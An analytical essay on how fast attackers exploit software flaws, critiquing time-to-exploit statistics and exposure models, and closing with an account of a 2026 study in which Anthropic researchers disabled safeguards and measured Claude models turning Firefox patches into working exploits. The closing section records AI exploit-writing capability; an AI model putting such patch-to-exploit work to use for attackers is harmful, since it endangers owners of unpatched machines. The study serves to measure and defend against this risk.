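Zero-day campaigns this long do happen. In 2012, Bilge and Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days, according to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's summary. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. A zero-day can therefore pull down the average time to exploit even though nearly all the attacks on it came after disclosure. In that average, one 312-day case cancels out 31 flaws that attackers exploit ten days after the patch.

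Most of the vulnerabilities in Google's data are zero-days. Of the 138 in the 2023 study, attackers first exploited 97 as zero-days and 41 as n-days. Zero-days have been the majority since the start of the series, where Metrick and colleagues found that attackers first exploited only 42% of the flaws after the patch. If the 63-day mean covers a similar set of flaws, the median was already negative in 2018–19, years before the mean turned negative in 2024.

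Mandiant's 2023 figure also excludes 15 flaws with unusually long delays, which would have raised the mean to 47 days, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, a summary on a small technology site. If the 47-day mean covers all 138 flaws, the 15 excluded ones averaged about 390 days. Excluding them is defensible, since a few very late attacks are weak evidence of typical speed. But 47 days is longer than the previous period's 32 days, so whether the figures show attackers speeding up at all depends on how Mandiant treated outliers in the earlier period.

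The n-days matter most for patching, and their timing hardly changed between Mandiant's first study and the 2023 one. Metrick and colleagues found that attackers exploited 12% of flaws in the first week after the patch and another 15% in the rest of the first month. Among n-days alone, that is about 29% within a week and 64% within a month. StackHawk (2026), a security vendor's blog post, quotes later Google figures of 29% and 56% for the same periods, which fit 12 and 23 of the 41 n-days from 2023. Both samples are tiny, but if attackers were no faster to exploit n-days in the first month, the fall from 63 days to 5 must have come mainly from a larger share of zero-days, fewer very late attacks and the excluded outliers.

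The number of zero-days did not surge as the mean time to exploit turned negative. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

The average time to exploit depends heavily on the mix of flaws studied. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports an analysis in which the mean time to exploit fell from 745 days six years ago to 44 days last year. More than 80% of the exploited flaws in that data were n-days, compared with 30% in Mandiant's 2023 study, so it is unsurprising that one average is positive and the other negative.

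### The Luxembourg study of exploitation dates

In November 2026, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy of CIRCL, a computer incident response center in Luxembourg, published an attempt to measure how long attackers exploit a flaw before a fix exists. They used only open, machine-readable records and kept the source of every date so that anyone could see what kind of evidence supported it.

The initial dataset contained 3,758 vulnerabilities with some evidence of exploitation. Nearly all (98%) had a disclosure date, but only 590 (15.7%) had a dated patch. Fixes presumably exist for many of the others, because the records often list a fixed version without its release date. No record gave the date the vendor learned of the flaw.

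The exploitation dates were less reliable than they looked. For 2,401 of the flaws, the earliest date was the day a catalog listed the flaw. Only 875 had a first-hand observation, nearly always an exploitation attempt caught by a honeypot. Most of the remaining dates came from Telegram channel posts classified by a language model.

Catalogs also add flaws in batches. CISA listed 287 on November 3, 2021, the day its catalog opened, and an import of honeypot history added 324 on a single day in 2023. Of the exploitation dates, 1,041 fell on such days. These are the dates when catalogs listed the flaws, and the attacks may have begun years earlier.

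That left little data for the original question. Of the 590 flaws with dates for both patch and exploitation evidence, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded 135 with a batch date and 89 where both events fell on the same day in an unknown order. Of the remaining 366, the patch evidence came first in 307, by a median of 188 days, and the exploitation evidence came first in 59, by a median of 7.6 days. For the middle half of those 59, the gap was between 3.8 and 22.4 days, and for three it exceeded 90 days.

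The data can't support quoting 7.6 days as the time attackers have before a patch arrives. In 50 of the 59 cases, the starting date is a catalog listing, which comes after the attacks began and makes the interval too short. In 42 cases, the end date is a fix from Red Hat, a company that packages Linux software. The original project may have published its own fix earlier, which would make the interval too long. Only five cases start from a first-hand observation, and their median is 22.7 days.

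The study's corrections may be its most useful result. In a first run in October, 40% of the exploitation dates came from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code, because a data collector had recorded each new piece of code as an attack. Relabeling these entries cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86, and the median time from exploitation to patch fell from 39.5 to 10.6 days.

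Another catalog had copied the CVE record's publication time into 375 of its listing dates. Uncorrected, those entries would have raised the final count of flaws exploited before disclosure from 69 to 157. For 2,389 flaws, the evidence of exploitation came a median of 298 days after disclosure.

### The Zero Day Clock's median of zero

The Zero Day Clock website presents time to exploit as a countdown. It covers only flaws confirmed to have been exploited, roughly 1.5% of all published flaws. The table shows selected years from the site's *Methodology*, which groups flaws by the year in their CVE number. The last column is calculated here from January 1 of each year to May 11, 2026, the date of the site's last audit.

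| CVE year | Exploited flaws | Median (days) | Trimmed mean (days) | Exploited by publication day | Longest delay the data could contain (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% | about 3,050 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% | about 1,960 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% | about 1,230 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% | about 860 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 21 | 54% | about 500 |
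| 2026 | 44 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 68% | 130 |

Jericho likes the idea of the project but found two definitions of time to exploit on the site, one ending with confirmed exploitation and the other with the availability of an exploit. The published method partly mixes the two. The end date is normally the flaw's earliest date in the catalogs of CISA and VulnCheck, a US company that tracks exploitation. For older flaws without a catalog date, the site uses the date exploit code became public.

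The starting date causes more trouble because the Clock counts from a flaw's publication in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government database built on CVE records. Publication there can lag well behind the real disclosure, and Tenable measured an average lag of 15 days. Suppose a vendor announces and patches a flaw on June 1, attackers exploit it on June 6, and the NVD entry appears on June 16. The Clock's method gives −10 days and counts the flaw as a zero-day, although owners had five days to patch.

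This probably explains much of the large disagreement over zero-day counts. Jericho's comparison for 2024 found 320 in the Clock and 89 in VulnDB. Google, as noted above, counted 78. VulnDB competes with the Clock's sources, and Google counts only zero-days it has tracked itself, but their figures are close and come from separate teams.

For the early years, the end date is the weak point. If attackers used a flaw in July 2018, the month it was disclosed, but the first dated record of this is CISA's opening list from November 2021, the Clock's method gives a delay of more than three years. Late listings like this make exploitation in the older years look slower than it was, and late NVD entries add false zero-days. The exploit-code dates correct some of the late listings, but they measure when exploit code appeared rather than when attackers used the flaw.

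### Why recent years look faster

Even with perfect dates, the comparison between years would be misleading. By May 2026, attackers had had more than eight years to exploit a flaw from January 2018, but only about four months to exploit one from January 2026. The data leave out any 2026 flaw that attackers will first use in 2028, an omission statisticians call right truncation, so the 2026 flaws they include are the ones exploited quickly.

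An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 100 flaws disclosed on the same day will eventually see attacks. Attackers exploit 28 of them 20 days before disclosure, 16 after 30 days, 16 after 200 days and 40 after 900 days. An analyst who applies the Clock's statistics at different times gets these results:

| Time since disclosure | Flaws known to be exploited | Median (days) | Trimmed mean (days) | Exploited before disclosure |
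|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 44 | −20 | −2.5 | 64% |
| 1 year | 60 | 30 | 48 | 47% |
| 3 years | 100 | 200 | 386 | 28% |

All three rows describe the same flaws and the same attackers. If the rows instead covered flaws from three successive years, with the most recent on top, time to exploit would appear to have collapsed.

The Clock doesn't correct for this. None of its five data rules, which include dropping delays below −180 days and setting some same-day values to zero, gives different years the same follow-up time. The mean for 2018 is 830 days, which 2025 could not reach because its oldest flaws were less than 500 days old. All eight checks in the May audit passed, but they mostly confirm that the published rules reproduce the published numbers.

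StackHawk acknowledges that 2026 is a partial year but argues that a trimmed mean can turn negative only if most flaws are now exploited before disclosure. The example contradicts this, because its trimmed mean after 100 days is negative even though only 28% of the invented flaws prove to be zero-days over three years. Trimming removes the most extreme values, but the data still lacks the attacks that haven't happened yet.

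A fair comparison gives every group of flaws the same window. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) groups flaws by half-year and counts those that attackers exploited within 31 days of CVE publication. The count was 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 and roughly 200 in the first half of 2026. The latest count may still rise slightly as evidence comes in. But the number of published vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the latest half-year, so early exploitation is growing more slowly than the number of new flaws.

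VulnCheck also groups flaws by the year in which evidence of exploitation first appeared. On that basis, its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found the timing in 2025 "highly consistent" with 2024, with a median of 120 days for 2025. The Clock takes many of its dates from the same catalog but has a median of zero for that year. The main difference is that VulnCheck counts a 2019 flaw first exploited in 2025 toward its 2025 median, while the Clock counts it toward 2019.

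VulnCheck's median then fell to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers may have become faster, but grouping by year of exploitation has its own bias. A surge in new vulnerabilities lowers the average age of available targets, so the median can fall even if attackers treat each flaw exactly as before.

### Did AI cause the fall?

The Tom's Hardware headline *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* attributes the Clock's trend to AI. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) uses the Clock's medians to argue that AI agents have undermined the European Union's product-security law, but accepts that time to exploit was already shrinking before agents arrived.

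The timing of the decline fits poorly with AI as its cause. Google's mean fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023. The Clock's median had dropped from 771 days to 68 for flaws from 2021, before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Mayoral-Vilches cites no result earlier than April 2024 in which a language-model agent exploited real, already disclosed flaws, and that agent mostly failed without a written description of the flaw.

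Measuring the decline in days gives more weight to the early years, because the fall from 771 to 68 left at most 68 days for any later decline. In proportional terms, the Clock's median kept falling just as steeply, by a factor of 13 from 2021 to 2023 and about 10 from 2023 to 2024. But truncation also affects these later declines the most. It has much less effect on the number of flaws exploited by publication day, which can be calculated from the Clock's table. That number rises from about 150 for 2021 to 300 for 2024, then falls to 260 for 2025, the year in which an effect of AI should have been easier to see.

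Kutscher writes that Mandiant, which investigates such attacks, does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. In May 2026, Google reported the first case of an attacker having a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. By then, Google's figure for mean time to exploit had already been negative for two years. Earlier cases may have gone unnoticed, because finished exploit code doesn't necessarily show whether a person or an AI wrote it.

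Better observation could account for part of the trend. More organizations now watch for attacks, and VulnCheck counted 118 that were the first to report a flaw's exploitation in 2025. Microsoft, Apple and other operating system makers often disclose exploitation in the same announcement as the patch, so the recorded delay is zero or negative. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant's analysts thought better detection might also explain some of the growth in zero-days.

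The 2026 data contain one hint of faster n-day attacks. VulnCheck recorded 75 flaws first exploited between one and 31 days after publication in the first half of the year, compared with 80 in the whole of 2025, which is nearly double the pace. Over the same period, the share exploited by publication day fell from 29% to 23%, and the two groups together stayed at about 38% of the total. Attackers may have become quicker to exploit published flaws, or CVE records may be coming out earlier relative to the attacks, which would move cases from the publication-day group to the later one.

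Time to exploit could even rise because of AI. The average includes only flaws that attackers are known to have used, and VulnCheck added just 1.4 exploited flaws for every 100 published in the first half of 2026. Suppose attackers exploit 100 flaws an average of 10 days after disclosure, and AI then makes it worthwhile to attack 50 neglected ones 200 days after disclosure. The mean would rise from 10 days to 73, which would look like a slowdown even though attackers had become more capable and had more victims.

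A better test would separate flaws by difficulty, because an average over all exploited flaws can't show whether attackers are getting faster at exploiting the hard ones. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant's 2023 study compared an easy flaw with a hard one. Attackers exploited a simple login flaw in WooCommerce Payments, a plugin for online shops, soon after an exploit was available. They took much longer to exploit a memory flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software, despite immediate publicity and public exploit code, because exploiting it reliably meant getting past several layers of protection. If AI is shortening time to exploit, delays for flaws like Fortinet's should be falling toward those for easy ones.

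## Exposure: combining the two delays

An attacker can use a flaw against a machine only while somebody has a working exploit and the machine has no patch. Exposure counts the machine-days on which both are true. For a single flaw:

exposure = number of affected machines × area under S(t) from the day an exploit exists

The area is the average number of days a machine stays open to the exploit. If an exploit appears on day 10, a machine patched on day 30 adds 20 machine-days of exposure, and one patched on day 8 adds none.

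Attackers don't reach every exposed machine, and some break-ins cost far more than others, so expected harm needs two more factors:

expected harm = sum of (exposure × attack rate × loss per break-in) over all flaws that get exploits

The attack rate is the number of successful break-ins per exposed machine per day. Suppose a flaw affects 10,000 machines that stay exposed for 20 days on average, attackers break into one exposed machine in 10,000 each day, and each break-in costs $50,000. The exposure is 200,000 machine-days, which leads to 20 break-ins and $1 million of harm.

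### Thirty days, five days and six hours

The 2025 curve from Qualys gives the open share at four points in the first 90 days. If the daily patching rate is constant between two points, a and b, the area is:

area = (S(a) − S(b)) × (b − a) / ln(S(a) / S(b))

For the first week, this is (0.852 − 0.630) × 7 / ln(0.852 / 0.630), or 5.1 days.

| Days since KEV listing | Share open, start to end | Open days per machine |
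|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 85.2% to 63.0% | 5.1 |
| 7 to 21.2 | 63.0% to 33.1% | 6.6 |
| 21.2 to 90 | 33.1% to 11.9% | 14.3 |
| Total | | 26.0 |

An exploit that exists from the start therefore has 26 open days per machine by day 90. For a later exploit, the open days before it arrives are subtracted from that total, which removes 14.5 if it arrives after 30 days, 3.8 after five days and 0.2 after six hours.

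| Exploit exists after | Open days per machine | Added by the faster exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.5 | – |
| 5 days | 22.2 | 10.6 |
| 1 day | 25.2 | 3.0 |
| 6 hours | 25.8 | 0.6 |

Cutting the time attackers need to produce an exploit from 30 days to five nearly doubles the exposure. Cutting it from five days to six hours adds another 16%, most of which comes from the drop to one day. Each day cut adds more exposure soon after the patch's release, because more machines are still unpatched, but few days are left to cut. Once attackers need only a day, an instant exploit can add at most one more day of exposure per machine.

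These numbers are illustrative because the curve starts at the KEV listing, when the flaws already had exploits. A curve measured from the patch's release would start at 100%. The example uses the curve's shape to illustrate what would have changed if the exploits had come later.

The 90-day cutoff also makes exploit speed look more important than it is over a longer period. The same calculation on the latest one-year curve in Qualys's appendix gives about 52 open days for an exploit on day 30, 64 for one on day 5 and 68 for one after six hours. Going from 30 days to six hours adds only about 31%, because so much of the exposure comes from machines that stay unpatched for months. The appendix's figure for the share of machines still unpatched at year-end is probably too high, so the true effect of speed lies between the two calculations.

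The last step raises exposure proportionally more for owners who patch quickly. Suppose one group of machines is patched at 7% a day and another at 1% a day, both starting fully unpatched. Over 90 days, moving the exploit from day 5 to hour six raises the fast group's exposure from 9.6 to 13.5 open days per machine, or 41%. The slow group's exposure rises from 54 to 59 days, or 9%. For a company that patches everything on day 7, open time more than triples, from two days to almost seven. Moving the exploit from days to hours therefore adds little to total exposure, but a well-run company could reasonably consider its own increase large.

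Faster patching can offset faster exploits, but the size of the effect depends on how "twice as fast" is defined. If every machine's wait for a patch is halved, exposure with a six-hour exploit delay falls from about 26 open days to 16. This estimate extends the adoption curve past day 90 at its last measured rate. The reduction would more than offset the exposure added when the exploit delay shrinks from five days to six hours, but not when it shrinks from 30 days to six hours.

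If instead the daily patching rate for the whole population doubles at every point on the curve, the figure falls to about 12. Sixteen seems the safer estimate, because doubling the overall rate is a more demanding assumption. The quickly patched machines would run out sooner, so owners would have to patch the slow ones more than twice as fast to keep the overall rate that high.

### More flaws and more attacks

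Attackers can increase exposure only up to a limit by exploiting flaws faster, and that limit is much lower than the one for exploiting more flaws. Suppose vendors disclose 10,000 flaws, each on 1,000 machines, and patching follows the curve above.

| Share of flaws with exploits | Exploit exists after | Total exposure (machine-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 days | 4.4 million |
| 2% | 6 hours | 5.2 million |
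| 10% | 30 days | 11.5 million |
| 10% | 5 days | 22.2 million |

Raising the share from 2% to 10% multiplies exposure by five. With a 10% share and exploits that take 30 days to arrive, exposure is still more than twice as high as with a 2% share and exploits that arrive within hours.

A 2% share is realistic if it means flaws that attackers actually use. VulnCheck found a ratio of 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Qualys applies a stricter test, requiring remote exploitability, real attacks and working proof-of-concept code. Of the 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025, 357 met it, or 0.74%. A rise to 10% would be far above recent levels.

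Exploit code is much more common than attacks, however. According to Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), about 4,100 (19%) of the 21,667 flaws it collected in the first half of 2026 already had public or functional exploit code. Over the same period, Flashpoint tracked 239 flaws under active attack, some of which may have been older. Some of the code is presumably unreliable, but the gap suggests that attackers already have more exploits than they choose to use.

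Whether harm increases fivefold therefore depends on the attack rate. If the same attackers spread the same effort over five times as many flaws, the attack rate per exposed machine falls to a fifth and total harm doesn't change. Harm rises fivefold only if attackers can also run five times as many attacks, perhaps because AI does more of the work of finding victims and moving through their networks. People would still have to do that work if AI only wrote exploits.

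The effect of raising the attack rate also levels off, because the chance of a break-in cannot exceed 100%. At a 0.1% chance per day, a machine open for 22 days has about a 2% chance of being broken into, and a tenfold rise in the daily chance takes this to 20%. At 10% per day it is already about 90%, so more attacks or more open days add little. The harm formula multiplies its terms without this cap, so it works for rare attacks but overstates the harm from a worm that tries every machine on the internet.

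Attack rates change over a flaw's life too. Qualys calls its measure of exposure "Risk Mass" and gives the example of Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Microsoft support tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. The average affected organization had about 400 vulnerable machines and accumulated about 33,000 machine-days of exposure. About 12,000 of those came from the 30 days before disclosure, when attackers already had an exploit. The next 23 days added 6,200, and the period after that added 14,600.

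Some of those machine-days were more dangerous than others. Qualys reports that, before disclosure, China-linked groups used Follina against selected targets, including Tibetan organizations. Ransomware groups adopted it much later. An ordinary company probably faced little risk in the first 12,000 machine-days and considerably more in the last 14,600, though the formula would weight them equally if the attack rate were constant.

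Follina also shows a limit to the argument about hours, because attackers used it as a zero-day. Each day they had before disclosure added a full machine-day of exposure for every affected machine. This head start raised exposure by more than half compared with an exploit appearing on the day of disclosure. AI that finds zero-days could therefore add far more exposure per flaw than AI that shortens patch-based exploit writing from a day to an hour.

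### The Lohn and Jackson model

In the examples above, each exploit arrives on a chosen day. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, instead uses historical distributions of delays and changes them to represent better technology. A technical companion, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), gives the equations.

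The model has three delays, all independent of one another:

- Patch writing. Vendors have a patch ready at disclosure for 78% of flaws. The model concentrates on the other 22%, for which the share with a patch after t days is 1 − exp(−(t / 18.2)^0.57). This gives about half within ten days and 93% within 100.
- Patch installation. Once a patch exists, the share of machines that have it after t days is 1 − exp(−t / 144), a half-life of 100 days.
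- Exploit writing. The share of flaws with an exploit after t days is 0.135 × t^0.349 × exp(−0.00079 × t), or about half by day 50.

The model assumes that exploits spread instantly once written. The exposed share on each day is the share of machines without a patch times the share of flaws with an exploit. It peaks at 41% on day 55 and falls to 8.5% after a year. The area under this curve is the exposure per machine, as defined at the start of this section, averaged over machines and possible exploit arrival dates.

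Solving the equations for day 100 gives the following shares.

| Change in technology | Machines exposed on day 100 | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – |
| Instant patch writing | 31% | −17% |
| Installation five times as fast | 10% | −74% |
| Instant exploit writing | 60% | +60% |
| Instant exploit and patch writing | 50% | +33% |
| Instant exploit writing, installation five times as fast | 15% | −59% |

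Writing patches faster helps little because installing them takes much longer. If AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, attackers would benefit more than defenders. Installing patches faster helps most, and in the last row it more than offsets the effect of instant exploits.

The brief says faster installation decreases exposure by "400 percent" by day 100, but exposure cannot fall by more than 100%. In the equations, it falls from 37% to 10%, a drop of about three quarters. The old value is almost 400% of the new one, and Lohn and Jackson appear to have reported that percentage as the decrease. The same mistake affects their claim that the benefit of instant patch writing is "twenty times less" than that of faster installation. The correct ratio is about four. The corrected figures still support their recommendation to put patch installation ahead of patch writing, but by a smaller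 margin.

Like the move from 2% to 10% above, the 60% rise from instant exploits comes from more flaws having exploits, not from exploits arriving sooner. By day 100, 62% of flaws already have exploits in the baseline, and instant exploit writing raises this to 100%. It makes no difference on that day whether an exploit arrived in an hour or on day 90, so all of the increase comes from flaws that would otherwise have had no exploit yet.

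The baseline share is also far too high for ordinary flaws. The exploit equation reaches 79% after a year, whereas Householder and colleagues found public exploit code for about 4% of the vulnerabilities they studied. Lohn and Jackson fitted the curve to exploits in Exploit-DB and checked it against the holdings of a private developer, so it describes timing only for flaws that people chose to exploit. The 41% peak therefore doesn't represent the exposure from a typical CVE. The equation also can't describe the long tail, because its predicted share of flaws with exploits falls after day 442.

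Installation is probably too slow in the model. Lohn and Jackson took the 100-day half-life from Nappa and colleagues' 2015 study, but that study's survival analysis gave a median of 45 days from the start of patching. They acknowledge that installation may be somewhat faster than they assume, because their source did not separate installation time from the time taken to write the patch. With a 45-day half-life, the baseline exposure on day 100 drops from 37% to about 22%. The model's constant installation rate also omits the difference between quickly patched laptops and neglected routers.

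The model excludes zero-days because it assumes no exploit exists at disclosure. It also leaves out attackers' intentions, counting exposed machines whether or not anyone wants to break into them. But Lohn and Jackson acknowledge the uncertainty, and say such a model is mainly useful for making people state their assumptions.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release decisions, supports one of these results and contradicts another. It finds that how fast attackers work backward from a released patch has the least effect on their success, which fits the small gain from cutting days to hours. The speeds at which defenders write and test patches have the most effect, whereas Lohn and Jackson found patch writing unimportant. The two models probably disagree because they treat different steps as slow. Attackers in the game can also exploit flaws they have found themselves,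 so a slow patch leaves defenders exposed for longer. In Lohn and Jackson's 2022 model, the 100-day half-life for installing a patch outweighs any delay in writing it.

### A patching queue with growing numbers of attackers

Neither the worked example nor the 2022 model accounts for attackers attracting other attackers. In practice, news that a flaw is useful spreads, and a machine left unpatched for months may face many more attackers than one left unpatched for a week. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) combines this growth in the number of attackers with a queue of flaws waiting for a patch.

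New flaws appear at random. Defenders find each one after a random delay, add it to a queue, and patch one flaw at a time in order of discovery. Attackers find the flaw independently. Each active attacker draws in others at a constant rate, exploits the flaw once, and leaves, so the attacker population follows a branching process. The outcome of interest is the average number of successful attacks on a flaw before defenders patch it.

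Two differences between rates matter:

attacker growth = rate at which each attacker draws in others − rate at which each attacker finishes and leaves

effective patching rate = rate of patching − rate of new flaws

The average number of attacks is finite only if attacker growth is below both the effective patching rate and the rate at which defenders find flaws. The expected number of attackers grows as exp(growth × t), while the chance that a flaw is still unpatched eventually shrinks as exp(−r × t), where r is the slower of the two defensive rates. If growth exceeds r, the product of the two eventually rises, so each later day adds more attacks than the one before and the average total has no limit.

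Cosandal and colleagues illustrate this with invented rates. In their baseline, defenders can only just keep up, and attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. The researchers then double the speed of defense and the rates at which attackers arrive and draw in others. The last column below is an additional calculation from their formula, in which attackers also finish and leave twice as fast.

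| | Baseline | Attack and defense doubled | Attackers also leave twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Discovery by defenders | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching rate | 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20 | 2.00 − 0.80 = 1.20 | 2.00 − 0.80 = 1.20 |
| Average attacks per flaw | 34 | Unbounded | 6.6 |

Cosandal and colleagues conclude that equal AI improvements in attack and defense don't necessarily preserve security, because patching becomes fast enough but attacker growth overtakes defenders' discovery of flaws. Their warning about this bottleneck is fair, since extra patching capacity can't help with flaws that defenders haven't found.

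But the result depends on which rates AI speeds up. Cosandal and colleagues hold the leaving rate fixed to isolate the other effects, so attacker growth almost quadruples when the attack multiplier doubles. If AI also halves the time an attacker needs to exploit a flaw and move on, the average falls to 6.6, well below the baseline. If new flaws also arrive twice as often, the average returns to exactly 34, because everything happens twice as fast.

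The drop to 6.6 shouldn't reassure anyone, however, because it depends on the assumption that attackers leave after one success. A ransomware group with a working exploit would normally use it on more victims. The same assumption explains the paper's odd finding that making each attacker exploit flaws faster can reduce the total number of attacks, since faster attackers leave sooner and have less time to draw in others.

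Even when the average number of attacks per flaw is unbounded, most flaws attract a limited number. The average diverges because a few flaws stay open for a very long time while the number of attackers keeps growing. In practice, the supply of vulnerable machines would limit the attacks. Cosandal and colleagues also analyze a version in which interest in a flaw fades, and the average is always finite. Fading interest seems realistic for many flaws, though exploits for widely used products can remain popular for years.

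*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier model from an overlapping team that removes a flaw from the queue after its first successful exploitation. It therefore counts the flaws that attackers exploit before defenders fix them, but not how often they exploit each one. AI speeds up the arrival of flaws in the model as well as attack and defense, and the rate of successful exploitation can still rise more than proportionally. The faster arrival of flaws explains part of this rise. If twice as many flaws arrive each month and attackers win the race for the same share, the number of exploited flaws per month doubles.

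Yun and colleagues tested their queue on more than 4,000 flaws in open-source projects and found that patching times had a heavy tail, with very long delays much more common than an exponential curve would predict. This is a problem for the October model, which uses exponential delays throughout. If the tail is truly heavy, even slow attacker growth could make the average number of attacks unbounded.

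Like CERT/CC's model, both queues treat patching a flaw as a single event. Each describes the workload of one organization or project and has no counterpart to S(t).

### Which machines attackers choose

All of these calculations count machines equally, but attackers pick valuable ones. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) partly addresses this by weighting each flaw's exposure according to how exploitable the flaw is and how critical the affected system is. It also adds a penalty for overload. When more findings arrive than a security team can assess, dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones, and exposure rises for everything in the backlog.

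How much harm a faster exploit adds depends on how quickly owners patch their most valuable machines. Suppose owners patch three quarters of machines at 7% a day and the rest at 1%, as in the earlier example. If a break-in does ten times as much harm on the slowly patched machines, moving the exploit from day 5 to hour 6 raises total harm over 90 days by about 10%. If it does ten times as much harm on the quickly patched machines, the increase is 36%. Hospital equipment and old servers fit the first case, and a bank's well-managed laptops fit the second.

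Faster exploitation also lets attackers choose more valuable targets. A group that needs a month to write an exploit mostly finds neglected machines, whatever their value. If it had the exploit on the first day, it could choose among nearly all vulnerable machines, including those of rich companies that patch within a week. The attack rate and the loss per break-in would then rise along with exposure, so multiplying today's averages by a larger exposure would understate the harm.

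Other omissions make the estimates too high. An unpatched machine may sit behind a firewall that blocks the attack, or have the vulnerable service disabled. Qualys argues that testing whether an exploit works against a company's defenses would considerably shrink the list of urgent repairs. Qualys sells such a test, but the point is sound, and machines that the test rules out should also be excluded from the exposure count.

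Cyentia's data showed that organizations patch flaws with known exploits faster than other flaws, so an early exploit can itself lower S(t). Lohn and Jackson assume that patching and exploit writing are independent, and Cosandal and colleagues assume that a flaw's lifetime doesn't depend on how many attackers it has. The worked example also uses the same curve whether the exploit arrives after six hours or on day 30. If organizations learn of an exploit soon after attackers do and patch faster in response, the faster exploit adds less exposure than the example suggests.

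## Turning patches into exploits with AI

Each exploit in the worked examples above had an arrival date. For an n-day, that date depends mainly on how long someone takes to find the flaw by studying the patch and then write an exploit for it. Several tests published in 2026 measured how much AI models shorten that time.

### Why a patch reveals the flaw

A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so comparing the old and new versions shows roughly where the fault is. Security researchers call this patch diffing. If the new version of a mail server checks the length of a sender's name and the old version doesn't, someone comparing them can guess that an overlong name causes trouble in the old version. They still have to find an input that reaches the faulty code, and then a way to turn the resulting error into control of the program.

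Patch diffing is easiest with open-source software because the public change lists the altered lines. Closed-source vendors ship only a binary, the program compiled into processor instructions. Compiling discards the names, comments and much of the structure that help people read code. Decompilers reconstruct readable code, but they make mistakes. A new release also often mixes the security fix with unrelated changes. According to *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on compiled patches, comparing binaries has traditionally taken considerable expertise and often days or weeks.

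Few people had the skill to turn patches into exploits. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic write that this shortage of experts held back exploit writing more than any other step in an n-day campaign, although attackers also need time to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

However, they seem to be mistaken about how slow attackers used to be. They write that 16 of the 25 n-days in Mandiant's 2020 study took a month or more to exploit, but the percentages Metrick and colleagues gave in that study imply that attackers exploited about 16 of the 25 within a month. Some attackers were already fast without AI, at least on flaws they cared about. AI may matter more by letting many more people turn many more patches into exploits than by making attackers faster.

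The idea of automating this work dates back to at least 2008, when Brumley, Poosankam, Song and Zheng argued in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation is possible* that a program could derive exploits from patches without a human analyst. A 2009 talk at the Black Hat security conference covered "anti-diffing", according to the references in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of AI agents working from Linux patches. But automated exploit generation still took specialist knowledge and days of computation, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

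The survey contrasts those tools with a GPT-4 agent that exploited 87% of a set of disclosed flaws in a 2024 experiment. GPT-3.5, the open-source models of the time and commercial vulnerability scanners exploited none. But the GPT-4 agent mostly failed without a written description of the flaw. The 2026 tests are closer to real patch diffing because the patch was the models' main source of information about the flaw.

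### Anthropic's test on Firefox

Xiao and colleagues published their n-day study in June 2026. The strongest model they tested was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations since April. They compared it with weaker, public Claude models and turned off the safeguards that normally block such requests.

The first test used 18 fixes for SpiderMonkey, the Firefox engine that runs JavaScript from web pages. Each model received the changed source code, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. Xiao and colleagues removed Mozilla's regression test from the patch because it could have shown how to trigger the flaw. The models had no internet access and got three runs per patch. A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old version but not the new one.

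Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 patches, Opus 4.8 for 11, and the older Opus 4.5 for only two. Mythos Preview was also more consistent. The researchers gave three of the models 50 runs on every patch. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 on seven patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on one.

In the second stage, the models tried to turn a proof of concept into an exploit. The exploit had to read a secret file that JavaScript code should not be able to reach and, as in the first stage, had to work on the old version but not the patched one. Mythos Preview built eight exploits. Opus 4.8 had come close to Mythos Preview at causing crashes but built only two exploits. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other models built none.

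Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour. If an attacker had started when Mozilla published that fix, the exploit would have been ready 18 days before the fix shipped in Firefox 148. All eight exploits were ready after roughly 12 hours, assuming that work on every patch started at the same moment and counting only the fastest of three runs at each stage. Using the fastest run is a reasonable way to measure speed, because an attacker can pay for parallel runs and check which ones worked. But the results don't quite support the conclusion that a lone operator can turn a month's patches into exploits "in a single afternoon", since ten of the 18 patches yielded no exploit and the slowest success took half a day.

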